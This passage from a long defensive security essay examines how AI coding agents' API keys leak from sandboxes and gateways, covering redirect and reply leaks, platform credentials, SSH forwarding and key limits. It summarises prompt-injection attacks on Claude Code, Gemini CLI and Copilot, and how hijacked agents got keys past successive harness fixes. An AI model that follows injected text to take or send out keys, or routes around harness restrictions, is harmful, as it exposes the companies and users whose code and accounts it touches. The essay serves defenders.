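A gateway can also send a key to an approved address and still deliver it to the wrong party. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-54323* (2026) describes such a flaw in Daytona, a platform that runs sandboxes for agents. Before version 0.185.0, Daytona's software didn't check the server's certificate when it copied a Git project. Anyone able to intercept the connection could pose as the server, collect the Git credentials and put altered code into the sandbox.

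An intercepting gateway has even more reason to check certificates, because no other program will verify that the payment service is genuine. The refund tests accept the gateway's own certificate and never receive the payment service's.

A gateway can also expose a key by following a redirect. Web servers often answer a request with a redirect, which gives a different address to try. If the gateway repeats the request there with the same authorization header, the key may go to a host that nobody approved. Returning the redirect to the sandbox is safer, because the program there can then send a new request containing only the placeholder, and the gateway can check the new host before adding a key.

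Private container image registries create a similar problem. When an agent logs in, the registry's reply may name a separate server that issues login tokens, and the gateway has to send the stored password there. Docker's gateway accepts a login server on the registry's own host or one that Docker has already paired with the registry. The developer must register any other server's exact address beforehand, down to the trailing slash. The connection must also be encrypted. The rules are annoyingly strict, but looser matching could let a registry's reply direct the password to an unapproved server.

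### A key that comes back in the reply

The payment service has to receive the real payments key. If it answers a badly formed request with an error message that repeats the request's headers, the real key travels back through the gateway and into the sandbox. The agent can then read it, and so can an attacker who has hijacked the agent.

After Docker's gateway adds a custom secret to a request, it searches the headers and body of the reply for the key and masks any copy it finds. It looks for the key in its original form and in three common encodings. If the service returns only part of a reply, or uses an encoding the gateway doesn't support, the gateway sends the sandbox an error instead. A partial reply might contain half the key, which a search for the whole key would miss.

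Docker admits the filter can't guarantee that a key stays hidden. The filter doesn't inspect messages sent over WebSockets, connections that stay open so both sides can send data at any time. It can't recognise every way a service might transform a key, such as splitting it across several fields. Masking can also leave a reply in a format that the receiving program can't read.

The filter works only for custom secrets. If the shopping-cart company registers its payments key as one, the gateway will mask the key in an error message. The company's GitHub token and model-provider key normally go through Docker's built-in services, so they don't get this protection. A large service may be less likely to repeat a key than a small company's new API, but the gateway doesn't enforce this.

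Varlock makes a gateway that can be combined with Docker's and also removes keys from the body of a reply. Varlock's *Docker Sandboxes* claims that, as a result, a permitted service that repeats a header "cannot hand the real secret back to the agent". This is too confident, because any filter that searches for known forms of a key can miss an unfamiliar form. Still, filtering out a key is easier than detecting prompt injections, because the filter searches for a single known string. Unless the attacker also controls the service, he can't write the reply himself and can only use the hijacked agent to try different requests until one produces a reply that the filter misses.

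Some replies contain a key by design. With OAuth, a standard way to log in without giving a program the user's password, the service returns an access token. Docker's gateway normally keeps the token and passes a placeholder to the sandbox, and it will not perform the exchange over an unencrypted connection. But a kit can include a setting that sends the real token into the sandbox, so a developer should check for this setting before approving a kit that uses OAuth.

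### A key the platform brings in

A company can move all its keys into a gateway and still have one in the sandbox, because the platform that runs the sandbox uses keys of its own. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) reports that when a customer logged in to a sandbox with Daytona's command-line tool or software library, the customer's API credential was passed to a process inside the sandbox, which kept it in memory.

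Daytona's standard sandbox also let users gain full administrator rights without a password, which the company had chosen early on for developers' convenience. Anyone with a shell in such a sandbox could read the credential from memory and impersonate the account that had launched the sandbox. Customers who had built their own sandboxes without administrator rights were not vulnerable in this way.

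A coding agent has a shell, so a hijacked agent could have done the same. Even if a gateway had protected the shopping-cart company's payments key, the attacker might have taken the credential for the account that runs its sandboxes. Depending on what that credential permitted, he might have reached the company's other sandboxes. A gateway's rules for outgoing calls wouldn't have kept the credential out of the sandbox, because Daytona's login had put it there.

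A researcher reported the flaw on 9 April 2026, and Daytona patched every region the same day. Daytona rated the flaw high severity and told affected customers to replace their keys. A search of environment variables and files, like the one Corvic ran, could miss a credential that exists only in another program's memory. To find out what an agent can reach, a company should therefore search with the agent's full rights, including any administrator rights, after logging in the way its developers normally do.

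### When the gateway itself is taken over

An attacker who takes over a gateway gets every key it holds. If the gateway decrypts traffic, the attacker can also read customers' orders, change the amount of a refund on its way to the payment service, or plant instructions in a reply to the agent.

An attacker who hijacks an agent can use it to attack the gateway, because the agent can send the gateway any request. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from their sandbox through flaws in a package proxy, and a gateway is exposed to the sandbox in much the same way.

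The programs and files that a gateway relies on need protection too. Docker's gateway can fetch a key by running a helper program on the developer's computer, and Docker warns developers to keep such helpers outside any folder the sandbox can change. Otherwise a hijacked agent might edit the helper and have its own code run outside the sandbox. On Linux machines without a password store, Docker's software automatically saves keys in a file. It prints a notice, but any program that can read the file can then take the keys.

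In 2026, LiteLLM, an open-source gateway for calls to many different model providers, was affected by both a flaw in the gateway, CVE-2026-42271, and a supply-chain attack on its software packages. A company should update quickly to fix a flaw, but doing so installs malicious code if an attacker has tampered with the latest package. Code running inside a gateway's own process can read any key that process can read, regardless of the rules the company has written for its agents.

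A company whose gateway may have been open to attackers has to replace every key in it, and its agents may have to stop working in the meantime. After a flaw in the Linux kernel, CVE-2026-31431, for example, Daytona replaced all the API credentials associated with the machines that run its sandboxes, which it described as a precaution, and paused new sign-ups while it dealt with the problem.

### One gateway or many scattered keys

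Keys kept in many places have also been stolen. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, an open-source build tool, on the npm registry. Docker's *coding agent horror stories the 29 million secret problem*, which promotes the company's sandboxes, describes how the code used AI coding agents already installed on developers' machines to search for keys. According to @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策*, the code posted what it found to the victims' own GitHub accounts, and the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 2,349 leaked secrets from 1,079 repositories.

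A gateway's effect on the expected loss depends partly on how often the company reuses its keys. Suppose the company has 100 sandboxes, each with different keys and a 1% chance a year of leaking them. On average, one sandbox's keys leak each year. If a gateway holds all the keys instead and has a probability *q* a year of leaking them, the average loss is 100 × *q* sandboxes' keys a year. The gateway then reduces the expected loss only if *q* is below 1%.

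Now suppose every sandbox contains a copy of the same keys, as it would if the company gave all its agents one GitHub token. A leak from any sandbox exposes everything, and if the sandboxes fail independently, the chance of at least one leak in a year is:

*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

The gateway's chance of leaking now only has to be below 63%, which is a much easier standard. In practice, sandboxes don't fail independently, because the same malicious package or injection can affect many of them at once. This correlation brings the figure below 63%, but it also means that scattering different keys across sandboxes doesn't reliably spread out the losses, as the Nx attack showed.

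For a company that reuses keys, a gateway is therefore usually the better choice, even though the worst case may be worse. The company can limit the harm by dividing the keys. In Docker Sandboxes, the developer can store a key for one sandbox instead of all of them, and the healthcare company in *Caging the Agents* runs a small gateway beside each agent. An attacker who breaks into one of these gateways gets only that agent's keys. But if every gateway runs the same software, a flaw or a tampered package in that software can still expose all the keys.

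### What to test

Kennedy's method is a good way to test a gateway because it puts no real key at risk. The company stores a dummy key with a recognisable value, sets up two servers of its own, and checks what each one receives.

| Property | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keys go only to approved hosts | Approve the first server, then change the configuration to name the second | The second server receives the key |
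| Redirects don't carry keys | Have the first server redirect a request to the second, which has no approval | The second server receives the key |
| Replies don't return keys | Have the first server repeat the request's headers, both unchanged and encoded | The key appears in the sandbox |
| The log is complete | Compare the log with what both servers received | An entry doesn't show which key the gateway added and where it went |
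| Errors lead to refusal | Remove the key or stop the gateway, then send a request | The request reaches a server anyway |

The company should repeat the tests after every update to the gateway, its rules or a kit, since the Docker flaw appeared only after a kit had changed. It should also repeat them after a restart. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes another flaw in Docker Sandboxes, in which a block on ICMP, a protocol for network diagnostics, disappeared when Docker's background service restarted, so a test before the restart would have missed the flaw.

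The last test in the table distinguishes withholding a key from refusing a request. When a key is missing, E2B's gateway still forwards the request, while LangSmith's refuses it. Some products handle a missing key before the agent sends anything. If a kit needs a key and nobody is there to approve it, Docker starts the sandbox without the key and prints a warning if the kit marks the key as required. Starting without the key is acceptable as long as the network rules still apply. Under GitLab's default, they don't apply when a sandbox fails to start.

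Finally, the company should check that an ordinary refund test still works through the gateway, as Corvic did with a call to GitHub.

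## Keys that stay inside the sandbox

A gateway protects only the keys it holds, and some keys have to stay in the sandbox or end up there anyway. A hijacked agent can read whatever a process in the sandbox can read, because the agent's commands usually run on the same machine with the same rights. Encrypting a key file rarely helps, because the program that uses the key has to decrypt it, and the agent can run that program.

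A company can try to keep a key in the sandbox away from the agent by giving it to a process that runs under a separate account, whose files and memory the agent can't open. This fails if the agent has administrator rights, which it had in Daytona's standard sandbox. Unless somebody has tested the separation, it is safer to assume that an attacker who hijacks the agent can get any key on the machine.

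Several kinds of key can remain after a company installs a gateway:

| Key | Why it is in the sandbox | Could a gateway hold it instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key | The sandbox uses it to connect to the service that runs the agent | Usually not |
| Gateway session token | It identifies the sandbox to the gateway | No |
| Database password | Database logins don't use web requests | Only a gateway that handles the database's protocol |
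| Signing key | A program computes signatures from it | Only a gateway that can sign for that service |
| Browser cookie | The browser uses it to stay logged in | Rarely |
| OAuth token passed through | Somebody chose to give the agent's software the real token | Yes |
| Key in a project file | Somebody left it there | Yes, once every copy is gone from the sandbox |
| Newly created key | A service returned it in a reply | Only if the gateway recognises it in the reply |

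### Keys for the platform and the gateway

OpenAI's agent service can run commands in a sandbox that the customer provides. A program in the sandbox connects to OpenAI with an "environment key", and OpenAI warns that code written by the agent can read it. The key only permits connecting environments, so a thief couldn't use it to run up a bill for model calls, but could presumably connect their own computer to the company's account. OpenAI tells customers to keep their application key, which can be used to start sessions and make paid model calls, outside the sandbox.

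A platform key with more permissions is much more dangerous. GitHub Codespaces, which gives developers a computer in the cloud, puts a GitHub token on that computer. Researchers at Orca Security hid instructions in a GitHub issue, and GitHub's assistant Copilot processed them automatically inside the codespace. The researchers got the token out and used it to take over the repository. Both platforms left a key where the agent could read it, but only GitHub's key could change the company's code.

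A gateway also has to identify which sandbox is calling so that it can apply the right rules. Some gateways identify it by the network connection, while others give the sandbox a session token. Mehta (2026), in *Even the Best AI Agents Leak Secrets. Prompt Injection Is Why*, describes a gateway of the second kind, sold by his company, Cequence. The agent's software logs in with a token that the gateway issued.

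Mehta writes that a successful injection then yields "a token that cannot reach the target". This is true of direct calls to the payment service, which would reject the token. But if the gateway accepts the token from anywhere, a thief can send it refund requests from his own computer, and the gateway will attach the payments key. The session token is then a bearer credential for every service behind the gateway. Cequence ties each session to the network address where it began, which blocks a thief at a different address. This check doesn't restrict the hijacked agent or other machines that share the address.

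Session tokens often expire quickly, but that helps only if an attacker can't renew them. Mehta points out that software often keeps a short-lived access token beside the refresh token it uses to get a new one. An attacker who copies both can keep getting access tokens after the first expires.

### Keys a gateway can't add

The intercepting gateways described earlier work by changing a header in a web request. PostgreSQL logins use a different protocol, which has no such header. The database password therefore has to be in the sandbox unless the company finds a gateway that supports that protocol.

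Gaps can also appear within a single company's services. Docker notes that its built-in GitHub service doesn't add the GitHub token to requests for private packages in GitHub's npm registry, which has its own host. A developer whose installation fails might paste the real token into the sandbox, which would undo the protection for everything else the token can do. Docker documents the safer fix of registering the token as a custom secret for that host.

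Some services ask the caller for a signature in place of the key. The program computes it from the key and the request:

*signature = f(key, request)*

The function *f* makes it impractical to produce the right signature without the key, and any change to the signed parts of the request requires a new signature. A program with only a placeholder would compute a wrong signature. A gateway could replace that signature with a correct one, but the gateway would need code for that service's signing method and would have to sign after making all its other changes. Without such a gateway, the key has to be in the sandbox with the program. The key never travels over the network, so it isn't exposed to a server that receives the request, but a hijacked agent can still read it in the sandbox.

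Browser cookies cause a similar problem. When somebody logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a string it sends with later requests in place of the password. Most login cookies work for whoever holds them. An agent that runs a browser in its sandbox needs the cookies there, and once hijacked, it can copy them or use the browser while it is logged in. A gateway could hold the cookies in principle, but sites keep issuing new ones, and scripts on a page sometimes need to read them. The company can at least give the agent its own account on each site it needs, instead of copying the developer's browser profile into the sandbox, which would give the agent access to her email and everything else she is logged in to.

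### Keys that arrive by choice or in a reply

Sometimes a key is in the sandbox because somebody chose to put it there. For example, a kit's author can use the setting that sends real OAuth tokens past Docker's gateway, perhaps because the agent's software inspects the token or uses it in a way the gateway doesn't support. The setting passes on the service's whole reply, which may also contain a refresh token.

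A hijacked agent might also obtain a key that didn't exist when the company set up its gateway. Suppose the shopping-cart agent asks the payment service to create a test account, and the reply contains a key for that account. Docker's filter masks only secrets that the gateway inserted into the request, so it would let the new key through.

This is harmless if the new key works only on made-up orders. But if the payments key can create more keys with the same powers, a hijacked agent can request one and send it to the attacker, who can then use it from his own computer even though the original never left the gateway. The company should ensure the keys in its gateway can't create others, or have the gateway block calls that create keys.

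### Keys in project files

The most common key left in a sandbox is probably one that somebody put in a file for convenience. Docker says its sandboxes ignore the settings in a user's home folder but make those in the project folder available to the agent. Docker's *AI Coding Agent Horror Stories* explains how an agent can pick up a key there during ordinary work. When asked to connect a program to an API, the agent opens the configuration file to find the key's name, and the key's value enters the prompt. The agent may then copy the value into a test or a commit (a saved set of code changes).

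GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on keys in code. They are a vendor's own measurements.

| What GitGuardian measured | Result |
|---|---|
| New secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025 | 28.65 million, up 34% |
| Keys for AI services among them | 1.28 million, up 81% |
| Public repositories with at least one secret | 5.6% |
| Internal company repositories with at least one secret | 32.2% |
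| Secrets in public configuration files for MCP | 24,008, of which 2,117 worked |
| Working secrets from 2022 that still worked in January 2026 | 64% |

The growth rate depends partly on how GitGuardian counts secrets. It now counts about 21 million for 2024, fewer than the 23.8 million that Kenney and colleagues cite. The rise would be 20% if measured against the older count. GitGuardian also added 105 detectors during 2025, which may have found keys that earlier scans missed.

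For a company that gives an agent its private code, the 32.2% is more relevant than the figure for public projects. Developers seem to take less care with code they don't expect outsiders to see. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to tools. GitGuardian blames some of the MCP leaks on official set-up guides with instructions to put the key directly in the configuration file.

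Deleting one file may not remove a key from a machine. After Shai-Hulud 2, a campaign that spread malware through npm packages, GitGuardian analysed what the malware had collected from 6,943 machines, 59% of which ran automated jobs. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including shell settings and build output.

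GitGuardian also reports that 3.2% of commits naming Claude Code as a co-author in 2025 contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for people working alone, but fell to 13 per 1,000 by December, when the two rates were about equal. Docker's article repeats the claim that agent-written code leaks secrets twice as often but doesn't mention the later decline.

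These numbers are slightly inconsistent, because a yearly average of 3.2% can't be higher than a peak month of 31 per 1,000, or 3.1%. GitGuardian may have calculated them differently. The comparison also doesn't show that Claude Code caused the extra leaks. For much of the year its commits contained about twice as many lines, which gave each more room for a key, and its users may have been less experienced. GitGuardian stresses that a developer still decides what to publish.

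### Borrowing a key through an SSH agent

SSH, a protocol that developers use to log in to other machines and often to upload code, allows a middle option between holding a key in a gateway and leaving it in the sandbox. SSH login typically uses a pair of keys. The server has the public key, and the user proves that she has the matching private key by signing data from the login exchange. Many developers keep the private key in an SSH agent, a program unrelated to AI that produces signatures on request.

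Docker's gateway product can forward this program's connection into the sandbox. Commands there can then request signatures, while the private key stays on the developer's computer. Forwarding is on by default, although kits in Docker's newest format have to request it. A hijacked AI agent can't copy the private key, but while the sandbox is open it can log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network rules allow. Once the sandbox closes, the attacker can't get any more signatures.

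This resembles misuse through a gateway, but an SSH agent checks much less, because it helps open a connection and doesn't monitor what the AI agent then does with it. The shopping-cart company may have restricted its GitHub token to one repository and one pull request per run, but those limits wouldn't apply if the AI agent uploaded code over SSH with the developer's own key. The company would have to block SSH connections from the sandbox or forward a key that works only for that repository.

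Some results of a borrowed signature also outlast the session. Developers use the same mechanism to sign commits, as proof of who made them. If the shopping-cart agent adds a back door to the refund code and has the commit signed, the signature will still be valid years later and will identify the change as the developer's. The agent might also add the attacker's key to the list of accepted keys on a server where it can log in. Some SSH agents can ask the user to confirm every signature, though this has the same weakness as other approval prompts.

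### Removing a key before the agent starts

A key needed only for set-up can be removed before the agent reads anything. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex removes secrets after set-up, before the agent starts, and by default also cuts off network access at that point. This protects these keys as well as a gateway would and is simpler, because an injected instruction can't retrieve a key that is no longer on the machine.

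OpenAI's *Cloud environments* distinguishes "secrets", which only the set-up scripts receive, from "environment variables", which stay for the whole task. If the company mistakenly enters its GitHub token as an environment variable instead of a secret, the agent will have it throughout.

A set-up script can also leave a copy of a key on the machine. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a user whose project depends on private code describes a script that writes a GitHub token into Git's settings so that Git can download the code. Removing the token from the environment wouldn't remove it from those settings. The script would have to delete the setting after the download, and the company could then search the machine for the token before giving an agent access.

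Removing keys early also doesn't stop malicious packages from stealing them during set-up. Many packages run their own code during installation, when both the key and the network are available. The attackers behind the Nx packages stole keys at this stage. Set-up scripts should therefore have only the keys that the downloads require.

Other keys can't be removed because the work needs them. In another forum thread, *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a user explains that his program calls several language models, so it needs their keys for as long as the container runs. The shopping-cart company has the same problem. It can remove a token used only to download private code, but its refund tests need the payments key, and they run after the agent has read the stranger's issue.

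A gateway outside the sandbox can apply the same idea. Docker's gateway can add a key to requests during installation and stop before the agent launches. But it keeps adding keys for a host if any key meant for the later phase targets the same host, even under a different service name. Developers who rely on this cut-off should check which keys the gateway still adds once the agent is running.

### Comment and Control

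In April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed attacks on three AI agents that run in GitHub's automated jobs. They called the method Comment and Control because the attackers' instructions arrived in ordinary GitHub text and the stolen keys left through GitHub too. The table summarises SecurityWeek's article *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

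| Agent | Channel | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Keys appeared in a review finding or the job's log | Rated it critical, blocked one tool, paid $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | The attacker obtained a full API key | Added warnings to the system prompt, paid $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Hidden text in an issue | The agent got past the secret filter and the firewall | Called it a known architectural limitation, paid $500 |

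The first two agents started automatically. Copilot started only after someone on the project assigned it the attacker's issue, but that person wouldn't have seen the hidden text.

All three vendors confirmed the findings. Guan told SecurityWeek that the fixes left the cause in place, because each agent still had powerful tools and secrets on the machine where it read strangers' text. After Google's change, the Gemini agent had the same tools as before. Guan believes the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work with different wording, though he didn't try a full bypass after the fix. Mehta adds that none of the vendors had published a security notice or registered the flaws in the CVE catalogue, so people using older versions might never hear of them.

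The Johns Hopkins team then searched for the same weakness on a large scale. For *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a program that checks whether an outsider can start an automated job's agent, traces how the outsider's text reaches the prompt, and records which tools the agent can actually use. The program then writes and revises attack texts to suit those conditions. It found 4,174 GitHub workflows (files that define automated jobs) that an outsider could hijack, and eight such templates for n8n, another automation service. These involved 15 widely used packages, including the official ones for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen CLI and Cursor CLI.

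One of the team's examples, in Google's package for Gemini, shows that an agent can recover a key that is hidden from it but still on the same machine. The prompt marked the stranger's text as untrusted, and the harness permitted only a short list of commands and removed the keys from the environment it gave those commands. But the harness's own process still had the keys, and the agent could use permitted commands to recover them and post them in a public comment. Google acknowledged the flaw and fixed it.

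The 4,174 workflows could be hijacked, but that doesn't mean attackers have hijacked them. In some, an authorised person has to start the agent, so the attacker must hide the malicious text or change it after that person has checked it. Sandbox and network restrictions also stopped three simpler attacks in the live GitHub tests by Isbarov and colleagues.

### Fixes that closed exits and left the keys

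In July 2026, the security company Novee reported that it had hijacked agents in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own GitHub repositories with the companies' default settings. Elad Meged, who did the work, told Help Net Security (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*) that prompt injection only delivered the attack. The flaws were in the harnesses, where one part would approve a command as safe and another would publish the command's output without checking whether the output was safe.

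Meged attacked Anthropic's Claude Code package in several rounds. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that text in a GitHub issue first led the agent to run arbitrary commands on the machine and gave the attacker GitHub and Anthropic keys. Anthropic restricted the commands, but the agent could still read files that contained secrets, and the job published a report of what the agent read. After Anthropic closed that route too, Meged got secrets out through requests to a website that the harness approved in advance. By the last round, he said, there was "no outbound connection to an attacker, no writes, no logs".

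Meged doesn't think the fixes were careless. Anthropic runs dozens of checks in that pipeline, and each patch closed the hole he had reported. Anthropic also paid him in every round and eventually registered the flaw as CVE-2026-54316. But the agent could still read the keys after each fix, so he only had to find another way to get them out. He suggests that whenever one part of a harness uses another's output, the harness should check again whether the earlier approval still makes sense. This would block more ways of getting the keys out, but the keys would still be on the machine.

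In Google's case, the operator had configured a restriction, but the harness didn't enforce it when the command ran. Underhill reports that this flaw allowed the theft of credentials and could have led to tampering with software that other people install. Google gave it the maximum severity score, 10.0, and changed Gemini CLI's rules for what to trust when nobody is there to approve its actions. The change was large enough to break existing set-ups. Meged praised Google for calling the change an update to the trust model, because this acknowledged a problem with the design.

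In OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, an early stage of a job could write to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that a later stage would follow. An attacker could therefore pass instructions from an agent with few permissions to one with more. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and now documents the file as untrusted input, but projects with a similar design may still be vulnerable. If the shopping-cart company splits its job so that the agent reading the issue has no keys, it also has to stop that agent from writing files that the next agent, which has the GitHub token, will treat as instructions.

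## What a stolen key is worth and how to reduce it

Once a key has left the sandbox, the damage depends on who has it, how soon they use it and what it permits. In an experiment published in November 2026, Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University studied this by leaving keys for thieves to find. Over four months, they uploaded 300 container images to eight public registries without advertising them. Container images are packaged copies of software with everything needed to run it. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* reports that each image contained decoy keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and storage.

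All 100 images in the first round went to Docker Hub, a registry with over 14 million images. The fastest bot tried an AWS key 7.86 seconds after its image appeared. The median time to first use was 51 seconds, and bots had tried 93% of the keys within five minutes and all of them within 15. Docker Hub's download counter lags by five to six minutes, so even an owner who watched it constantly would usually have learned of the first download after a bot had tried the key.

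These first uses did little harm in themselves. Almost every bot began by asking AWS whose key it had, and about half of the network addresses sent no further requests. According to AndreyEx's *Утечки ключей в Docker Hub*, a Russian-language summary, the decoys gave no access to real company systems. The experiment therefore can't show how soon a thief would do damage with a real AWS key.

The OpenAI and Anthropic keys had real credit, and thieves were more patient with them. They tested the keys, waited, and then spent everything. After the researchers updated the images on day eight, thieves emptied the Anthropic accounts in one day. One OpenAI key sat idle until about a month after the last update, when 143 requests in under 24 hours used more than 18 million input tokens. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis suspect that thieves resell tested keys and that the buyers use them later.

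In the second round, the researchers restricted the permissions of some model keys. Nobody used a restricted key to consume tokens, apparently because the bots checked each key's permissions before deciding whether it was worth using.

### What carries over to an agent's keys

The 51-second figure describes keys leaked on Docker Hub and doesn't apply to keys stolen from an agent. Docker Hub publishes a list of its newest images, and many bots compete to search them first. AndreyEx reports that practically all use of the decoy AWS keys came through Docker Hub, so the figure doesn't describe other public registries either. A key that a hijacked agent sends to an attacker's server reaches one person, who may have a program that uses it immediately or may not look until the next day.

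The experiment more closely matches attacks in which the agent publishes the key, such as the Comment and Control attacks, where keys appeared in public GitHub comments. Agents seem to publish keys elsewhere too. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings in the format of an API key, posted by 101 agents. Some may have been fake or expired.

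Thieves also take keys from the places where agents keep them. NadMesh, a botnet (a network of hacked machines under one operator), spread in July 2026 by attacking servers exposed to the internet, including AI services. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) reports that it collected cloud keys from environment variables and configuration files, which did not require prompt injection. The operator's control panel showed a count of 3,811 different AWS keys, although other figures on the panel contradicted each other. Buyers have no reason to care how a key was stolen, so thieves probably test, hold and resell keys taken through prompt injection in similar ways, though the timings are less likely to match.

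Some stolen keys are worth far more than others. Binarly's *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026) describes a search of Docker Hub that found 199 working credentials, including 54 OpenAI keys, the most common type, and four live keys for the payment company Stripe. Binarly also found two GitHub tokens with no expiry date in development images for Apache Doris and Apache Impala, two open-source database projects. A thief with a model key can spend the owner's credit, but a thief with these tokens could have accessed private Apache infrastructure and changed source code, and so might have been able to attack everyone who installed the software.

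### Limits on theft and limits on misuse

Some of the restrictions a company can put on a key work against a thief who uses it outside the sandbox but have little effect on a hijacked agent that uses it inside.

| Limit | Thief using the key elsewhere | Hijacked agent using it in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Fewer possible actions | Fewer possible actions |
| Spending cap | Less money lost | Less money lost |
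| Short lifetime | No late use or resale | Little effect during the session |
| Address restriction | Blocked, unless he can use a permitted address | No effect |
| Binding to a private key | Blocked, unless he also gets the private key | No effect |
| Decoy key | An alarm if he tries the decoy | An alarm if the agent tries the decoy |
| Revocation | Access ends | Access ends |

### Scope and spending caps

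A key's scope has to be narrowed at the service that issues it, because moving the key to a vault doesn't change what it permits. Kenney and colleagues recommend tokens tied to individual users instead of shared administrator tokens.

Limiting a key's scope can remove only the powers that the agent doesn't need. No one spent money with the restricted model keys in the Stony Brook experiment, but the shopping-cart company can't copy that restriction, because its agent has to consume tokens to work. A spending cap suits this key better. Each account in the experiment held a fixed balance, which acted as a kind of cap, so thieves who drained the OpenAI and Anthropic accounts spent only about $60.

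The period of a spending cap matters as much as the amount. A thief who goes unnoticed for 30 days can spend $1,500 under a cap of $50 a day, but only $50 if the cap applies to the life of the key. The thief may also exceed the cap if the provider counts usage with a delay. A spending cap does not protect data, because downloading every customer's address may cost only a few cents.

### Short lifetimes

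A company can have a key expire an hour after issue. A key stolen at a random moment in that hour has 30 minutes left on average, about 35 times the median delay before bots tried the AWS decoys. A program can request hundreds of refunds in half an hour. Bots would have tried more than half of the decoys in time even if the keys had expired one minute after publication.

Short-lived keys are still worth using because they are useless to anyone who finds them after they expire. A one-hour key would have expired long before thieves emptied the Anthropic and OpenAI accounts. Expiry also disables copies forgotten in old logs and code. *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked keys, collected 431,875 AWS secrets from public sources such as code, datasets and build logs. Of the keys it tested,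 88% still worked. It found 768 that gave full control of a company's account, including 526 "root" keys, the most powerful kind that AWS issues.

Giving keys a short lifetime achieves little if the sandbox also holds a refresh token that a thief can copy, so the company should issue new keys from outside the sandbox. A hijacked agent will still receive each new key until its session ends, so the company also has to end the session to limit misuse.

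### Tying a key to an address or a private key

An address restriction makes a service accept a key only from listed network addresses. Bots tried the decoy AWS keys from more than 5,000 addresses, and restricting the keys to the owner's address would have blocked them all. The restriction wouldn't have blocked a hijacked agent, because its calls come from the same address as the developer's refund tests.

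The address also has to belong to the company alone. Cloud sandbox providers may send many customers' traffic through shared addresses, so a thief could rent a sandbox from the same provider and use the stolen key there. A developer's laptop has a different problem, because its address changes whenever she works somewhere else.

A sender-bound token works from any address but requires the caller to have a private key as well, which the caller never sends. There are two standard ways to do this. One is called DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", and works as follows:

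1. The program creates a private key and a matching public key, and sends the public one when it asks for a token.
2. The login server issues a token tied to a fingerprint of that public key.
3. For each call, the program uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the method, the web address, the time and an identifier that it uses only once.
4. The service checks the signature, the details of the call and the time, and confirms that the public key matches the fingerprint.

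With the other method, mutual TLS, the program gives its proof when the encrypted connection is set up. It presents a certificate and shows it has the matching private key, and the service checks that the token belongs to that certificate. An intercepting gateway opens its own connection to the service, so with this method the gateway would need the private key.

With either method, a thief can't use the token alone. But if the private key is in a file next to the token, he can take both. The company has to keep the key in something that can sign without revealing it, such as a security chip or a program outside the sandbox. This arrangement has the same weakness as it does with SSH, since a hijacked agent can still request signatures for its own calls.

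With DPoP, a hijacked agent could also sign statements dated in the future and send them to the attacker along with the token. The service can prevent this by requiring each statement to include a random value it recently supplied. Many services offer neither method for ordinary API keys.

### Decoys and revocation

A decoy key gives no access, but it alerts its owner when somebody tries it. The Stony Brook researchers' AWS decoys recorded over 140,000 calls. They also hid alarms in the images that would go off if anyone ran the software, but these caught far fewer thieves. None went off in the first round and only three did in the second, because the bots searched the files without running anything.

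The shopping-cart company could put a decoy key in the project folder, next to the real configuration, and give it a name that looks valuable. On Docker Hub, images whose names suggested sensitive systems were downloaded more than twice as often as those with bland names. Since most thieves test a key before exploiting it, a thief who tries the decoy may set off the alarm before doing any damage. But someone who wants the payments key and recognises it by its format may ignore the decoy. The agent could also cause a false alarm by trying the decoy when another key fails.

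An alarm is useful only if the response comes in time. On 22 April 2026, attackers used credentials stolen from the security company Checkmarx to put malicious images in a trusted Docker Hub repository. WeAreDevelopers' *How Docker caught a supply chain attack in 83 minutes* presents the response as a success, and it probably was, but 83 minutes is almost a hundred times the median delay in the Stony Brook experiment. To act before bots do, the company would need software that revokes the other keys as soon as the decoy's alarm goes off.

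Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure disable leaked keys automatically, notify the owner, or both, according to *Keys on Doormats* (2026), which found 1,748 working keys for 14 services exposed on the web. AWS places leaked keys under a quarantine policy, but Constantin reports that the policy still allows many damaging actions. All of these responses begin only when someone spots the key in public, so they aren't triggered if a hijacked agent sends the key straight to the attacker.

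After attackers used stolen publishing credentials to distribute malicious copies of Trivy, a program that checks software for vulnerabilities, Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* advised affected companies to revoke all credentials at once and only then issue new ones. If a company replaces its keys one by one, an attacker with a key that still works may be able to read the replacements. Revoking everything stops the agents for a while, so the company should know beforehand which keys it has and how to replace each one. Kenney and colleagues suggest recording the owner, permissions, expiry date and replacement procedure for every connector, and practising revocation before an emergency.

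### An estimate with invented numbers

A rough estimate can help a company decide which limits are worth the trouble:

*expected yearly loss = attacked sessions × chance of hijack × chance the key gets out × loss per key*

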